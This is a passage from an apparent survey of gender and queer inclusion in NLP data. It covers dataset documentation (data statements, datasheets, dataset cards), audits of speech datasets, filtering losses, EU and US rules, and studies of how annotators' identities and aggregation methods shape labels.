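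Even a large surplus of words for one gender might make no measurable difference to a finished assistant, because the general model that developers start from has usually already learned gendered associations from far more text. Testing this would require training the same model on the original dataset and on a balanced version, then comparing the two.

Word lists are most useful for showing that a dataset contains almost none of the words on them. A comparison between two large totals can depend on a single word like "love" or "great". But if a search for "xe", "ze" and similar pronouns returns only a handful of matches, and many of those are typing errors, the dataset has almost no neopronouns in the forms on the list. Someone who wants an assistant to understand "call Sam and tell xem I'm late" will have to collect such sentences elsewhere.

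## Audits of dataset records: which genders are recorded and what is documented

Even a better word list would rarely show who wrote a dataset's text, who labelled it or what was deleted beforehand. Only the people who built the dataset can supply that information, and in 2018 two groups of researchers proposed standard documents for recording it.

### Data statements and datasheets

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a document specifically for language data. They cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers failed to name the language studied, which always appeared to be English. A data statement has fields for the language and for the people who wrote and labelled the text, so the author has to state any default, such as English, or admit to not knowing it.

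*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Its datasheet works for any kind of data and has seven groups of questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance.

| Subject | Data statement (2018) | Datasheet |
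|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which texts the builders chose and why | Why they made the dataset, for whom and with whose money |
| Language | A standard language tag and a description of the dialect | No separate question |
| Writers or speakers | Number, age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, disordered speech | Whether the data identify groups such as genders, by what method, and how large each group is |
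| Annotators | The same personal details, plus relevant training | Who collected the data and what they earned |
| Situation | Time, place, intended audience, scripted or spontaneous, genre and topic | When and how the builders collected the data |
| Consent | No separate field | Notice, consent, a way to withdraw it, and ethics review |

Data statements and datasheets cover different parts of the feminist case. A data statement records the annotators' social position but not their pay, and a datasheet does the reverse. *The Pile* (2021), a large collection of training text, has both.

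Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers, because they hoped that writing them would make builders think again while they could still change the dataset. The ready-made suggestions in the bias-report form based on data feminism make it faster to complete but reduce some of that reflection.

Bender and Friedman tried their format on about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy collected for hate speech research. The statement records that the first search terms came from feminist Facebook groups, and that the researchers chose expert annotators partly for their attitudes to intersectional feminism. Readers could use these details to trace a disagreement with the labels to those choices, or to find labels made from that standpoint.

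The current version is McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). It has 17 parts, including new ones on limitations and maintenance, and builders can use it to plan a dataset before collecting data. McMillan-Major and Bender tell builders to use gender categories the community itself has chosen and to state whether people reported their own gender or somebody estimated it. If nobody asked, they recommend citing a survey of the wider population, such as all Wikipedia editors, instead of guessing from names. This avoids misgendering individuals, though the wider population may differ from the people in the dataset.

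### A data statement for an invented dataset

Suppose a company has built HomeHelp, a collection of 6,000 conversations for training a household assistant. A short data statement might contain these entries.

| Field | Entry | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Workers received role cards such as "a mum planning dinner" and "a dad fixing a shelf". The builders deleted conversations containing any of 300 banned words. | Some stereotypes come from the cards, and some text is missing |
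| Language variety | en-GB and en-IE: informal written English from Britain and Ireland | The assistant may struggle with other kinds of English |
| Speaker demographic | 150 crowdworkers aged 18 to 64. In their own words, 85–90 were women and 55–60 were men; fewer than ten gave another answer or none. | A shortage of women writers would not explain a masculine skew |
| Annotator demographic | Three male engineering students aged 23 to 27, one of whom wrote the guidelines | Labels such as "rude" rest on three similar people |
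| Speech situation | March 2026. Pairs of strangers typed to each other, one playing the assistant. | People may talk differently to a real device |
| Text characteristics | Cooking, cleaning, childcare and repairs | The data contain little about paid work |
| Other | The builders did not ask about income | Nobody can check whether poorer households took part |

An engineer who counted words in HomeHelp would find "mum" near "dinner" and might conclude that the company should hire different workers. The first row of the table suggests rewriting the cards instead, which would be cheaper. The last row is also useful because it states a gap, so readers won't assume that somebody checked.

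The statement gives the number of women but not their share of the messages, so ten men could have written half the dataset. It also cannot show that three women would have labelled the conversations differently.

### Queer speakers in eight speech datasets

Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues (2026), in *Queer inclusion in speech datasets*, used such records to ask who is missing. They examined six English speech datasets that developers are likely to use to test whether software works equally well for different people. For comparison, they added two that researchers had made with and for queer speakers: the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech corpus (MAGES) and A Palette of Transmasculine Voices (PTMV). All four auditors had ties to Meta, which made two of the datasets.

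The audit gives the share of queer speakers as a percentage. The table converts these percentages to approximate numbers of people.

| Dataset | Maker | Speakers | Gender options | Queer speakers on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | Non-profit | 94,911 | Male/masculine, female/feminine, non-binary, transgender | 0 |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Meta | About 5,567 | Cis man, cis woman, transgender man, transgender woman, non-binary | 80 (1.44%) |
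| Fairspeech | Meta | 593 | Male, female (disputed) | 0 |
| Edinburgh accents (EdAcc) | Academic | 122 | Speaker's own words | 1 (0.82%) |
| English Dialects | Google | 120 | Male, female | 0 |
| L2-ARCTIC | Academic | 24 | Male, female | 0 |
| PTMV | Academic | 20 | Speaker's own words | 9 (45%) |
| MAGES | Academic | 14 | Speaker's own words | 14 (100%) |

In this audit, "queer" means a recorded gender other than cisgender man or woman. None of the six general datasets has a label for sexual orientation, so the audit could not count gay, lesbian or bisexual speakers. The zeros therefore mean that nobody is recorded as queer. A trans man who chose "male", for example, would not be counted in the last column.

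The entry for Fairspeech is uncertain because Sheppard and colleagues contradict themselves. They list its gender options as strictly binary, but also write that speakers could identify as something else. To explain why the dataset has no such speakers, they quote researchers who dropped non-binary people because they had too few utterances from them. They cite a paper on an earlier Meta dataset, Casual Conversations, for the quotation, so the researchers probably excluded non-binary people from that dataset, not Fairspeech.

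### An option is not a speaker

Adding gender options to a form may achieve little. Common Voice accepts recordings from anyone with a microphone and lets contributors select "non-binary" or "transgender", but none of its approximately 95,000 contributors is recorded as either. Casual Conversations v2 has about 80 such speakers, with a seventeenth as many people.

The options may be part of the reason. They are mutually exclusive, so a trans woman must choose between "female" and "transgender", as if trans women were not women. PTMV's participants, who described themselves freely, combined words like "trans", "non-binary" and "masculine". Some people may also prefer not to attach the word "transgender" to a public recording of their voice.

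The categories have also changed over time. Sheppard and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Attanasio and colleagues that used Common Voice 16.0, in which 8 to 86 speakers per language had chosen "other". Every speech model tested in that study performed markedly worse for these speakers. The audit does not explain what happened to these speakers' records, and the zero in version 22.0 may be partly due to new labels.

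Even when people do choose the option, the dataset may have too few of them to measure anything. Suppose that a speech recogniser's error rate varies between speakers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The margin of error for a group's average is then about

1.96 × 10 / √*n*

where *n* is the number of speakers. With 80 speakers the margin is about 2.2 points either way, and with 8 it is about 7. (For groups as small as 8, the true margin is slightly larger.) EdAcc's single speaker gives no estimate of variation at all. Sheppard and colleagues consider all six datasets insufficient for robust measurement. That is too pessimistic for Casual Conversations v2 if the question is whether a large gap exists for the group as a whole, but it is fair for trans men, trans women and non-binary people taken separately.

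Anyone building a dataset to test software on non-binary speakers needs a target number of them, and a way to recruit them, before recording starts. Adding a gender box to the form is worth doing because it lets participants describe themselves accurately, but it doesn't recruit non-binary speakers.

### Four tensions in collecting speech

Sheppard and colleagues trace the shortage to four conflicts between the habits of AI developers and the needs of queer speakers.

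The first conflict they identify is between scaling and inclusion, and Common Voice is the clearest example. Developers hope that a large enough collection will include everyone, but openly identifying as queer carries risks that an open invitation does not reduce.

Efficiency also conflicts with engagement. Crowdsourcing is quick, whereas the MAGES and PTMV researchers, who were queer, recruited through social media and, for MAGES, word of mouth. The MAGES, PTMV and EdAcc teams each disclosed an ethics review. The teams behind the other five datasets did not mention one in their papers, although large companies may have conducted reviews internally.

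Access and autonomy conflict over what happens to a recording after it is made. Seven of the eight datasets are freely available. To obtain the eighth, MAGES, a researcher must first meet its creator and explain the purpose. PTMV is open but intended for clinical work such as voice coaching, and Meta allows developers to test models on its two datasets but not to train on them. All three are workable ways to limit use, though a licence relies on people obeying it.

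The last conflict, between static categories and fluid identities, is the hardest to resolve. Software tests require groups, but people may describe themselves differently over time or depending on who they are with. Labelling people's voices also risks exposing them.

The audit gives stronger evidence for the gaps in the data than for their causes. Sheppard and colleagues inferred the conflicts from dataset papers and earlier research, and they recommend that future studies ask queer speakers directly. The eight datasets differ in size, pay, country and purpose, so nobody can tell which difference kept people away.

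### How often builders fill in the forms

Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing datasets, adopted a version of these documents early. According to *Datasets* (2021), the site's "data cards" drew on both proposals, and whoever uploads a dataset writes the card by hand. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) counted 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023 but only 7,433 cards (31%).

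More popular datasets tend to have more complete cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, users may demand it, or well-funded teams may produce both good data and good cards. Whatever the reason, a typical download comes with better documentation than a typical dataset.

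The sections most relevant to gender usually have the least content. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and recorded which sections were fully or partly filled in.

| Part of the card | Cards with content |
|---|---|
| Description of the dataset | 68% |
| Structure of the data | 67% |
| Additional information | 46% |
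| Who produced the source data | 18% |
| How the builders created the dataset | 17% |
| Considerations for use, such as social impact and bias | 9% |

Dataset builders describe the file format far more often than the people who wrote the text. The part of the dataset card that would cover the writers' gender is usually blank.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) extended the comparison to four repositories. Very few of the datasets had more than half of the expected information. Hugging Face had the highest average and the UCI repository the lowest, but the differences were small. The age of the datasets may explain some of the differences, since all the sampled Hugging Face datasets had been updated since the start of 2021 and none of the UCI ones had.

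Complete documentation can still mislead if it describes a dataset only as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) discusses XTREMESPEECH, a collection covering four countries and four languages, as a strong example of the practice Bender and Friedman recommend. But annotators of its Kenyan part agreed barely more often than chance, with a kappa of only 0.13, and a reader could not have guessed this from documentation of the whole collection. Similarly, a statement that half of a dataset's writers are women could hide a medical section written almost entirely by men.

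These counts don't measure whether documentation changes what anyone does. The most relevant evidence is an experiment by Karen Boyd, published in 2021, in which machine-learning engineers worked on a problem with flawed training data. Those who received a datasheet were more likely to notice the ethical issues. But engineers may notice that a dataset has no non-binary speakers and still use it because they have no other. To show an effect on products, researchers would have to follow teams with and without documentation and compare the datasets they chose and the errors their systems made.

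### What filters remove

It is easier to document what a dataset contains than what its builders removed. The standard historical example is C4, a web collection whose makers removed text about LGBTQ people by deleting every page that contained a word on a banned list. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues found that pages mentioning "gay" or "lesbian" were among the most likely to be removed. In the samples of deleted pages they read, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were neither sexual nor offensive, so the filter removed many ordinary pages along with those it was meant to exclude.

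Stranisci and Hardmeier later found the same trade-off with a wider range of methods in *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025). They reviewed technical reports on language models to see how developers filter text, then tested those methods. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination more under-represented. Dorn and colleagues (2024, cited by Sheppard and colleagues) found that language models detecting harmful speech were biased against gender-queer dialect, so replacing word lists with language models is not a simple remedy.

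Better documentation would make such losses easier to find. McMillan-Major and Bender ask builders to list the keywords and filters they used and explain each one. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the builders kept the raw data. This matters even more, because an outsider can then compare the text before and after filtering. HomeHelp's company could publish its 300 banned words and have somebody read a sample of the deleted conversations. Both are cheap, and reading the sample might reveal that the list had removed every conversation where a worker mentioned being a lesbian.

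### Legal requirements in late 2026

The European Union has the more detailed rules on training data. Under Article 10 of the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems, such as software for ranking job applicants, must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also identify gaps and use data that are "sufficiently representative" of the people the system will be used on. Much like a data statement, the required practices cover the data's origin, its labelling, and assumptions about what it measures. However, the documentation goes to authorities and assessors, so the public may never see it.

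These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the act to postpone the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Article 10 also does not cover most translation services and voice assistants, because they are not normally high-risk.

The amendment moved the rules on sensitive data to a new Article 4a. A developer may use such data to detect and correct bias only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The developer must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record the reasons, and delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends. The permission now also covers other AI systems and models, but there is no duty to look for bias in them.

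The legal list of sensitive data includes sexual orientation and health but not gender. A company can therefore record that a speaker is a woman without relying on Article 4a, but stricter rules apply if it records that she is a lesbian. The label "transgender" is a less certain case because it may reveal something about health.

The relevant US federal rules cover government purchases. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, criticizes ideas including "transgenderism" and intersectionality. The White House budget office (OMB) implemented the order that December through *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which requires new federal purchases of language models to include contract terms on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

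Agencies have been applying the memo throughout 2026. They had until 11 March to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025), and the Department of Energy (2026) sent its purchasing staff instructions in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for many agencies, issued AI contract terms ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The terms took effect on 19 October (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). The Pentagon followed with guidance on the two principles (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026).

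The neutrality rule covers a model's output, not its training data. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes the rule's central sentence, which forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A system that translates every surgeon as a man because surgeons are men in its training data would probably comply, since nobody intended the bias. A developer who deliberately balanced the translations might have to justify the change as more accurate or disclose it. The exception for visible judgments leaves some room to follow the feminist recommendation to state one's position openly, but a supplier who wants federal contracts may find it safer not to address gender at all.

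### Recording gender without exposing people

*Towards participatory speech dataset curation* (2026) notes that stating a gender other than man or woman can "out" a speaker, whereas ticking "male" or "female" does not out a cisgender person. Voices are also harder to anonymise than text. Dataset builders have to decide whether to ask about gender, how to store the answer and what to publish, and they can make each decision separately.

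McMillan-Major and Bender recommend publishing gender for the dataset as a whole rather than for each person, and using ranges when groups are small. Every group needs a range, even the large ones. If a company reports 150 speakers, 89 women and 60 men, anyone can subtract and find that one person gave another answer or none. With HomeHelp's ranges of 85–90 and 55–60, the remaining group could have from zero to ten people.

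Gender totals are enough to describe a dataset, but testing whether a speech recogniser makes more errors for non-binary speakers requires knowing which recordings are theirs. The company could keep the gender labels in a separate file, let only a few people use it, and run tests for outside researchers. It would publish error rates only for groups large enough that individuals couldn't be identified. Outsiders would have to trust the company's results, so it might be better for an independent organisation to keep the file.

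Speakers can make some of these choices themselves. Builders could use a form that lets speakers describe their gender in their own words, then ask for separate permission to use the answer for testing, include it in published totals, or attach it to the recording. Speakers who refuse all three can still contribute recordings, and the builders can report the number of these speakers in the data statement.

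## Labelling studies: how the choice of annotators changes the data

Readers can learn from a data statement who labelled a dataset, but not whether other people would have labelled it differently. To find out, researchers have to give the same text to several people and compare their answers. Most dataset builders already collect several answers for each text but usually keep only one.

### Majority vote and retained disagreement

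Dataset builders typically write a short list of categories, such as "abusive" and "not abusive", and ask several annotators to choose one for each text independently. The builders then check how often the annotators agree and keep the most common answer as the correct one, or "gold standard". James (2026) writes in *Counting on Consensus* that human annotation is still the foundation of reliable data in NLP, and that agreement has become harder to measure as tasks have spread from simple categories to marking passages and rating text on scales.

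Feminist critics object that this procedure treats one reading as correct and the rest as noise, even when the annotators in the minority know more about the subject. Dataset builders also fix the categories before annotation begins, so an annotator who thinks the question is wrong cannot record that. Cao and Daumé found that their crowdworkers relied on stereotypes to interpret pronouns, and concluded that such judgements can make a poor gold standard. They suggested hiring or consulting people with direct experience of the subject.

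Suppose five annotators judge whether a post contains a slur. Two say yes and three say no. The dataset's builders could record this result in several ways.

| Method | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | No |
| Retained distribution | 0.4 |
| Any "yes" counts | Yes |
| Individual labels | Yes, yes, no, no, no, each with an annotator's code |

Majority vote gives the better record when a question has a correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each of the five is right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time:

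0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

Whom a writer meant by "she" is a question of this kind. But voting cannot correct a stereotype that all five annotators share.

The distribution is more useful when readers react to the post differently. A platform's staff might think that showing a slur does twice as much harm as hiding a harmless post. If the recorded label is 0.4, the expected harm is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for showing the post and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for hiding it, so they should hide it. If the recorded label is "no", they would show it without knowing that the vote had been close. They must make a yes-or-no decision in either case, but the distribution lets them weigh the two harms.

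The figure of 0.4 is imprecise because it comes from only five annotators. A standard 95% interval for the share of similar readers who would say yes runs from about 12% to 77%. The figure also doesn't show who said yes. If the two who did were the only queer annotators, the disagreement may reflect their experience, but it may mean nothing if one of them was tired. Keeping the individual labels preserves that information, at some risk to the annotators' privacy.

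A dataset of gender stereotypes from FBK, an Italian research institute, combines four annotators' yes-or-no answers for each text into one score. Its builders combined the answers because they thought disagreement was informative. A majority vote would also have left two-two splits unresolved. But all four annotators were cisgender and sensitive to gender issues, so the score shows the spread of opinion within a fairly narrow group.

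### Gender bias in an archive's catalogue

Lucy Havens and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh set out a method for creating a dataset, built the dataset, and discussed it with people who might use it. The text comes from the university archive's catalogue, in which archivists describe letters, photographs, degree certificates and other items.

In their 2020 method, Havens and colleagues ask researchers to identify five groups: themselves, the people who produced the data, the institutions that provide access to it, the people it describes, and the people who use it. Researchers then work with members of each group to establish whom the project includes and excludes, what it counts as knowledge, and who could gain power from it. Many people in the catalogue are long dead, so for them the team wrote a "data biography", a history of who collected the data, when and why.

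Havens, Terras and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty and Inclusivity in Gender Bias Annotation*, present a taxonomy of 11 labels. Some mark gendered words or the gender that a description gives to a named person, with "unknown" as an option. Others require more judgement, such as "Omission", which applies to a description of a group portrait that names two men and a woman but calls the fourth person "his mistress". In 2020 the team still planned a single gold-standard dataset, but by 2022 they had decided to publish each annotator's labels alongside a merged version.

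Five women labelled 11,888 descriptions containing about 400,000 words. Havens was the lead annotator, and the other four were PhD students with experience in gender studies or archives. The students earned £18.52 an hour, almost twice the minimum wage. The team acknowledged the annotators' lack of gender diversity, but argued that a dataset made by women still challenges a catalogue written largely from men's perspective.

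Agreement was measured with the F1 score, which for two annotators is twice the number of labels they share, divided by the total number they gave. If one marks ten passages as stereotypes, the other marks eight, and six of these match, F1 is 12/18, or 0.67.

| Label | Agreement between annotators (F1) |
|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns and roles | 0.71 to 0.99 |
| Stereotype | 0.57 at best |
| Generalisation (such as "he" for people of any gender) | 0.56 at best |
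| Omission | 0.48 at best |

The first row differs from the others partly because of how the labelling was done. A program first labelled the pronouns and roles, and the annotators only corrected its mistakes, so they all started from the same labels.

Havens and colleagues read the low agreement scores as a sign that gender bias is subjective, but their own account suggests more mundane causes for some of the disagreement. One annotator did not mark a shortened name as an omission if the full name appeared elsewhere in the collection, while two others did. Annotators also confused "generalisation" with "gendered role", and the team had to rewrite the definition afterwards. Clearer instructions would have prevented both problems, and neither reveals much about the annotators' views.

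The annotators never used the label "non-binary". They could apply it only if a description used words such as singular "they" or "Mx.", which earlier cataloguers seldom used for a named person. The team point out that non-binary people may still be in the catalogue. Even with an inclusive label, annotators cannot identify them from descriptions that don't indicate they are non-binary, so finding them would take historical research.

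### Classifiers trained on the merged labels

Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, trained classifiers to find omissions and stereotypes in the descriptions. They avoided pretrained language models, which would have brought in biases from other text.

The merged dataset keeps almost every label that any annotator gave, so it resembles the "any yes counts" row of the earlier table, and this affects how to read the results. Keeping these labels makes sense for a tool that flags descriptions for review, because an archivist can dismiss a false alarm but won't see a description the tool missed.

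| Comparison (F1) | Omission | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators with one another | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Annotators with the merged dataset | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Best classifier with the merged dataset | 0.68 | 0.84 |

Havens and colleagues note that the classifiers' scores are higher than the annotators' agreement with one another. That comparison favours the software, because the first row measures agreement between two individuals and the last measures agreement with a pooled answer. The second row is a closer comparison, although it favours the annotators, whose own labels are part of the pool. By that measure, the best classifier does slightly better than the annotators on stereotypes and clearly worse on omissions. Software can therefore learn the pooled judgement of five women fairly well, but this doesn't show that their judgement was right.

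The team then discussed the labels with ten of the university's archivists, librarians and other heritage staff in a two-hour workshop. The staff found problems that agreement scores could not have revealed. One participant asked why "housekeeping" did not count as an occupation. The taxonomy defined an occupation as a paid job, so two annotators who followed it perfectly would have agreed with each other while both skipping women's unpaid work. Hiring more varied annotators would not have solved this, because the definition excluded that work.

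The participant who asked about housekeeping also objected that the dataset labelled Elizabeth II's gender as "unknown". The annotators had followed the rule that a label must rest on words in the same description, which protects people from guesses about their gender. The participant said that applying this rule to a queen hid the fact that some women had held power.

Staff also worried that someone might delete the gendered words the software marked. Many women appear in old records only under a husband's surname, and one participant warned that "if you lose 'Mrs.' then you lose all of their identity". Most debiasing methods aim to remove gendered associations, but these archivists use them as evidence. They wanted the software to flag descriptions so that people could decide what to add.

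The participants disagreed about what the labels meant. A description of one woman's newspaper cuttings mentioned housekeeping and was labelled "stereotype". One participant thought this might do her "a huge injustice" if housekeeping was her life's mission. Another thought the stereotype was the phrase "general interests", which made serious reading sound trivial. Both were experienced heritage professionals at the same institution, and a user could not have known from the label alone which objection the annotator had in mind.

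The workshop was small, and participants were in the awkward position of judging their own employer's catalogue. Some called the discussion "intimidating". Nobody used the software in daily work, so the study shows what staff thought of it but not whether it improves a catalogue. The dataset and classifiers are part of Havens's (2024) doctoral thesis, which puts quality before quantity and accuracy before efficiency. The workshop is a good argument for those priorities, because people who knew the records found faults in two hours that had remained after some 400 hours of labelling.

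### Rules for marking gender in translations

*ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a newer set of rules for translation data, treats the queen differently. It tags personal names as ambiguous by default but makes an exception for well-known public figures whose gender is on record, so an ordinary Elizabeth would be ambiguous and Elizabeth II feminine.

ConGA covers translation from English into Italian, whose adjectives and participles often show gender. In the English text, annotators mark each mention of a person as feminine, masculine or ambiguous, with a number identifying the person. In the Italian text, they mark only words whose form shows gender. An adjective with the same form for everyone gets no tag, so researchers can see when a translator avoided choosing a gender. In one example, a model translated "you're still dry, you're just being nice" with a feminine word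 for "dry" and a masculine one for "nice", although both words described the same person.

Of the 1,559 English tags, 909 were ambiguous. Two translation models, TowerLLM and mBART, each gave a gender to 250 ambiguous mentions that the researchers could match with the Italian. TowerLLM used the masculine 215 times (86%) and mBART 221 times (88%).

These percentages depend on a rule that masculine forms never count as neutral. Italian speakers conventionally use the masculine plural for a mixed group, and someone who accepts that convention would not call every such translation biased. Rescigno and colleagues state in their guidelines that they take the feminist side, so a reader who disagrees can recount the data under another rule. But the scheme has no tag for a person known to be non-binary.

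One trained linguist did all the tagging, and the paper gives no agreement score. This hardly matters for Italian word endings, because grammar determines the tag. But deciding whether an English context "strongly" implies a gender takes judgement, and a second annotator's tags would have shown how much the results depend on it. Still, many tags would have to change to overturn a ratio of six or seven to one.

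### A transphobia dataset labelled by trans and non-binary people

Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues (2025), in *TIDEs*, chose annotators for their experience of the subject. They collected 3,479 posts from Tumblr, Truth Social, YouTube and Reddit and labelled each as transphobic or not. The first author labelled every post, and one of four hired annotators also labelled it independently. All the annotators were trans or non-binary. The hired annotators earned $20 an hour, could add to the written list of transphobic arguments, and could stop at any time without penalty.

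The two annotators initially disagreed on 543 posts, or about 16%. If each labelled about 45% of posts transphobic, the share in the final dataset, they would agree on about half by chance, so the kappa would be roughly 0.7, which is fairly good agreement for such a task.

The two annotators settled their disagreements in meetings. In one comment, the writer wondered why people called someone a girl when "he looks like a guy". One annotator read this as misgendering a trans woman, and the other read it as defending a trans man. Nothing in the comment showed which reading was right. They labelled it transphobic because the writer was judging a stranger's gender by appearance.

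Deciding labels in a meeting preserves more information than a vote because people have to give reasons. The team added notes such as "anti-queer" or "uninformed" to some difficult posts, but still gave every post one final label. The method comes close to a tactical consensus, a working agreement for one purpose, though a user who reads only the final labels will not see which posts were hard to agree on. The first author also took part in every decision, so one person's outlook influenced the whole dataset.

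The team trained two models on most of the posts, then used posts held back for testing to compare the models with Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity.

| Model | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (a language model) trained on TIDEs | 0.81 | 82% |
| Simple word-count model trained on TIDEs | 0.77 | 79% |
| Perspective API, identity-attack score | 0.74 | 71% |
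| Perspective API, toxicity score | 0.72 | 63% |

(The paper's precision and recall figures for Perspective seem to be the wrong way round, because they don't fit its accuracy on the same posts. If so, its toxicity score found about nine in ten transphobic posts but also flagged many harmless ones.)

Both trained models did better than Perspective, but this does not show that trans and non-binary annotators produced better labels. The same team labelled the training and test posts, which gave the trained models an advantage in matching that team's judgements. Perspective is also a general toxicity detector. A model trained on cisgender annotators' labels might have beaten Perspective by as much on test posts those annotators had labelled. Lameiro and colleagues report no comparison with other annotators.

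The case for choosing these annotators rests more on their ability to recognise anti-trans language. Some anti-trans writers use coded abbreviations or write about "males" when they mean trans women. In *Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter*, Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2025) similarly found that anti-trans sentiment in chatbots' answers was often subtle, and that interpreting it required deep understanding from trans people with varied perspectives. People who encounter such language every day learn to interpret it more easily, though others can learn too.

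### Whose judgements datasets match

An earlier study, *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023), compared existing labels with the judgements of many different groups. Volunteers from 87 countries relabelled 300 items from each of two datasets, one about whether actions are socially acceptable and one about hate speech. In return, they saw how their answers compared with other people's and with software's. The researchers averaged each group's answers and calculated the correlation with the original labels, where 1 would be a perfect match.

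"NLPositionality" (2023) found that datasets and models best matched the judgements of white, college-educated and younger people from English-speaking countries. Non-binary people and people whose first language was not English were among the groups whose judgements they matched least. The models included GPT-4, so the model results are now historical, but datasets from that period can remain in use for years.

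The result for non-binary people is weaker than it looks because it is based on few labels. On the questions about acceptable behaviour, non-binary volunteers gave 858 labels, roughly three per item, while women gave 4,368, roughly fifteen per item. An average of three labels varies more by chance than an average of fifteen, which lowers its correlation with any other measure.

The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, gives a rough idea of the effect. It estimates the reliability of an average of *k* labels from *r*, the reliability of a single label:

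reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is about 0.45, close to the agreement in the study, the averages have reliabilities of about 0.70 for non-binary volunteers and 0.92 for women. Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability. Women's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with those of Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements. If non-binary people held exactly the same views as women, theirs would be about

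0.60 × √(0.70 / 0.92) = 0.52

The observed figure was 0.51. Santy and colleagues did not make this calculation, which assumes that labels were spread evenly over the items, but it means the gap for Delphi could come almost entirely from the number of volunteers. Group size doesn't explain every result. People from countries the researchers class as Confucian gave only 528 labels, yet matched the acceptability dataset about as well as people from English-speaking countries did (0.75 and 0.76).

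### How well identity predicts a label

The case for varied annotators assumes that people in different social positions will label differently. The evidence that women and men do so is mixed. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested four well-known datasets, including one on emotion in text, and mostly found no statistically significant difference by gender. In Santy and colleagues' study, women's and men's ratings correlated almost equally with the labels in the acceptability dataset (0.74 and 0.73). Correlations can miss some differences, though, because the two scores would be the same even if women judged every action one point more harshly than men did.

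Averages can also hide large differences on particular items. Women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad on average (−1.33), while men (−0.38) and non-binary people (−0.33) rated it closer to "okay". One would expect gender to matter for an item like this, and a dataset with few such items could easily show no overall effect.

The same item shows why one annotator cannot represent a group. The non-binary annotators' answers had a variance of 4.33. On a five-point scale from −2 to 2, three people answering −2, −1 and 2 would produce exactly that variance and that average. If those were the answers, the group's average came out as "okay" although nobody in it had chosen "okay". Had the builders hired only one of the three, their "non-binary view" would have depended entirely on which one. The TIDEs annotators' disputes support the same conclusion, as does Harding's warning that people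 who share an identity do not share a standpoint.

Some disagreement arises because annotators change their minds or make mistakes. *Consistency is Key* (2023) argues that researchers should also measure whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. Its review of published work found that few studies report this. Without this check, dataset builders who keep every label may preserve mistakes as if they were perspectives. In the five-person example, the score would move from 0.4 to 0.2 or 0.6 if one person changed their mind.

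Reflexive annotation is another way to tell these cases apart. Annotators state how their own position affected a label, for instance "I marked this as a slur because people shouted it at me at school" or "I don't know this word, so I guessed". A builder could then discount the guess and keep the slur label even if most annotators disagreed with it. Similarly, the Edinburgh annotator's notes on shortened names showed that what looked like a difference of opinion from the labels alone was a different reading of the rules. Such notes take time to write and may contain private information. People also don't always know why they reacted as they did, so a stated reason is evidence about a label but not a full explanation of it.

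To test directly how much annotators' identities matter, researchers could give trans and cisgender annotators the same posts and instructions, then ask everyone to label some of the posts again a few weeks later. Hypothetically, a trans and a cisgender annotator might disagree on 25% of posts, two annotators from the same group on 16%, and one annotator with their own earlier labels on 10%. Only the difference between 25% and 16% would be evidence that group identity affects labels. The dataset's builders would still have to read the posts that account for this difference to decide whose labels to use.

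## Controlled tests of language models: masculine defaults, misgendering and the effect of changing the data

Keeping every annotator's label gives a better record of how people read a text, but it doesn't show what a model trained on that text will do. To test that, researchers give the model two inputs that are identical except for a cue to gender. If the outputs differ by more than the model's ordinary variation, the cue caused the difference. This test can't show where the model learned to respond that way. To investigate that, researchers change the training data and train the model again.

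### One changed word

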